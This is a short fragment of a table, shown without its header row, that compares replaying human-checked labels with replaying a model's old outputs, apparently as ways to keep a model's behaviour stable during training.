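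| Replay of checked labels | Whoever checks the labels | Yes, through ordinary training | Partly | Yes, and it actively corrects known faults | It has no direct protection |
| Replay of old outputs | None | Yes, but without judging it | No | No | The model copies it on stored inputs |
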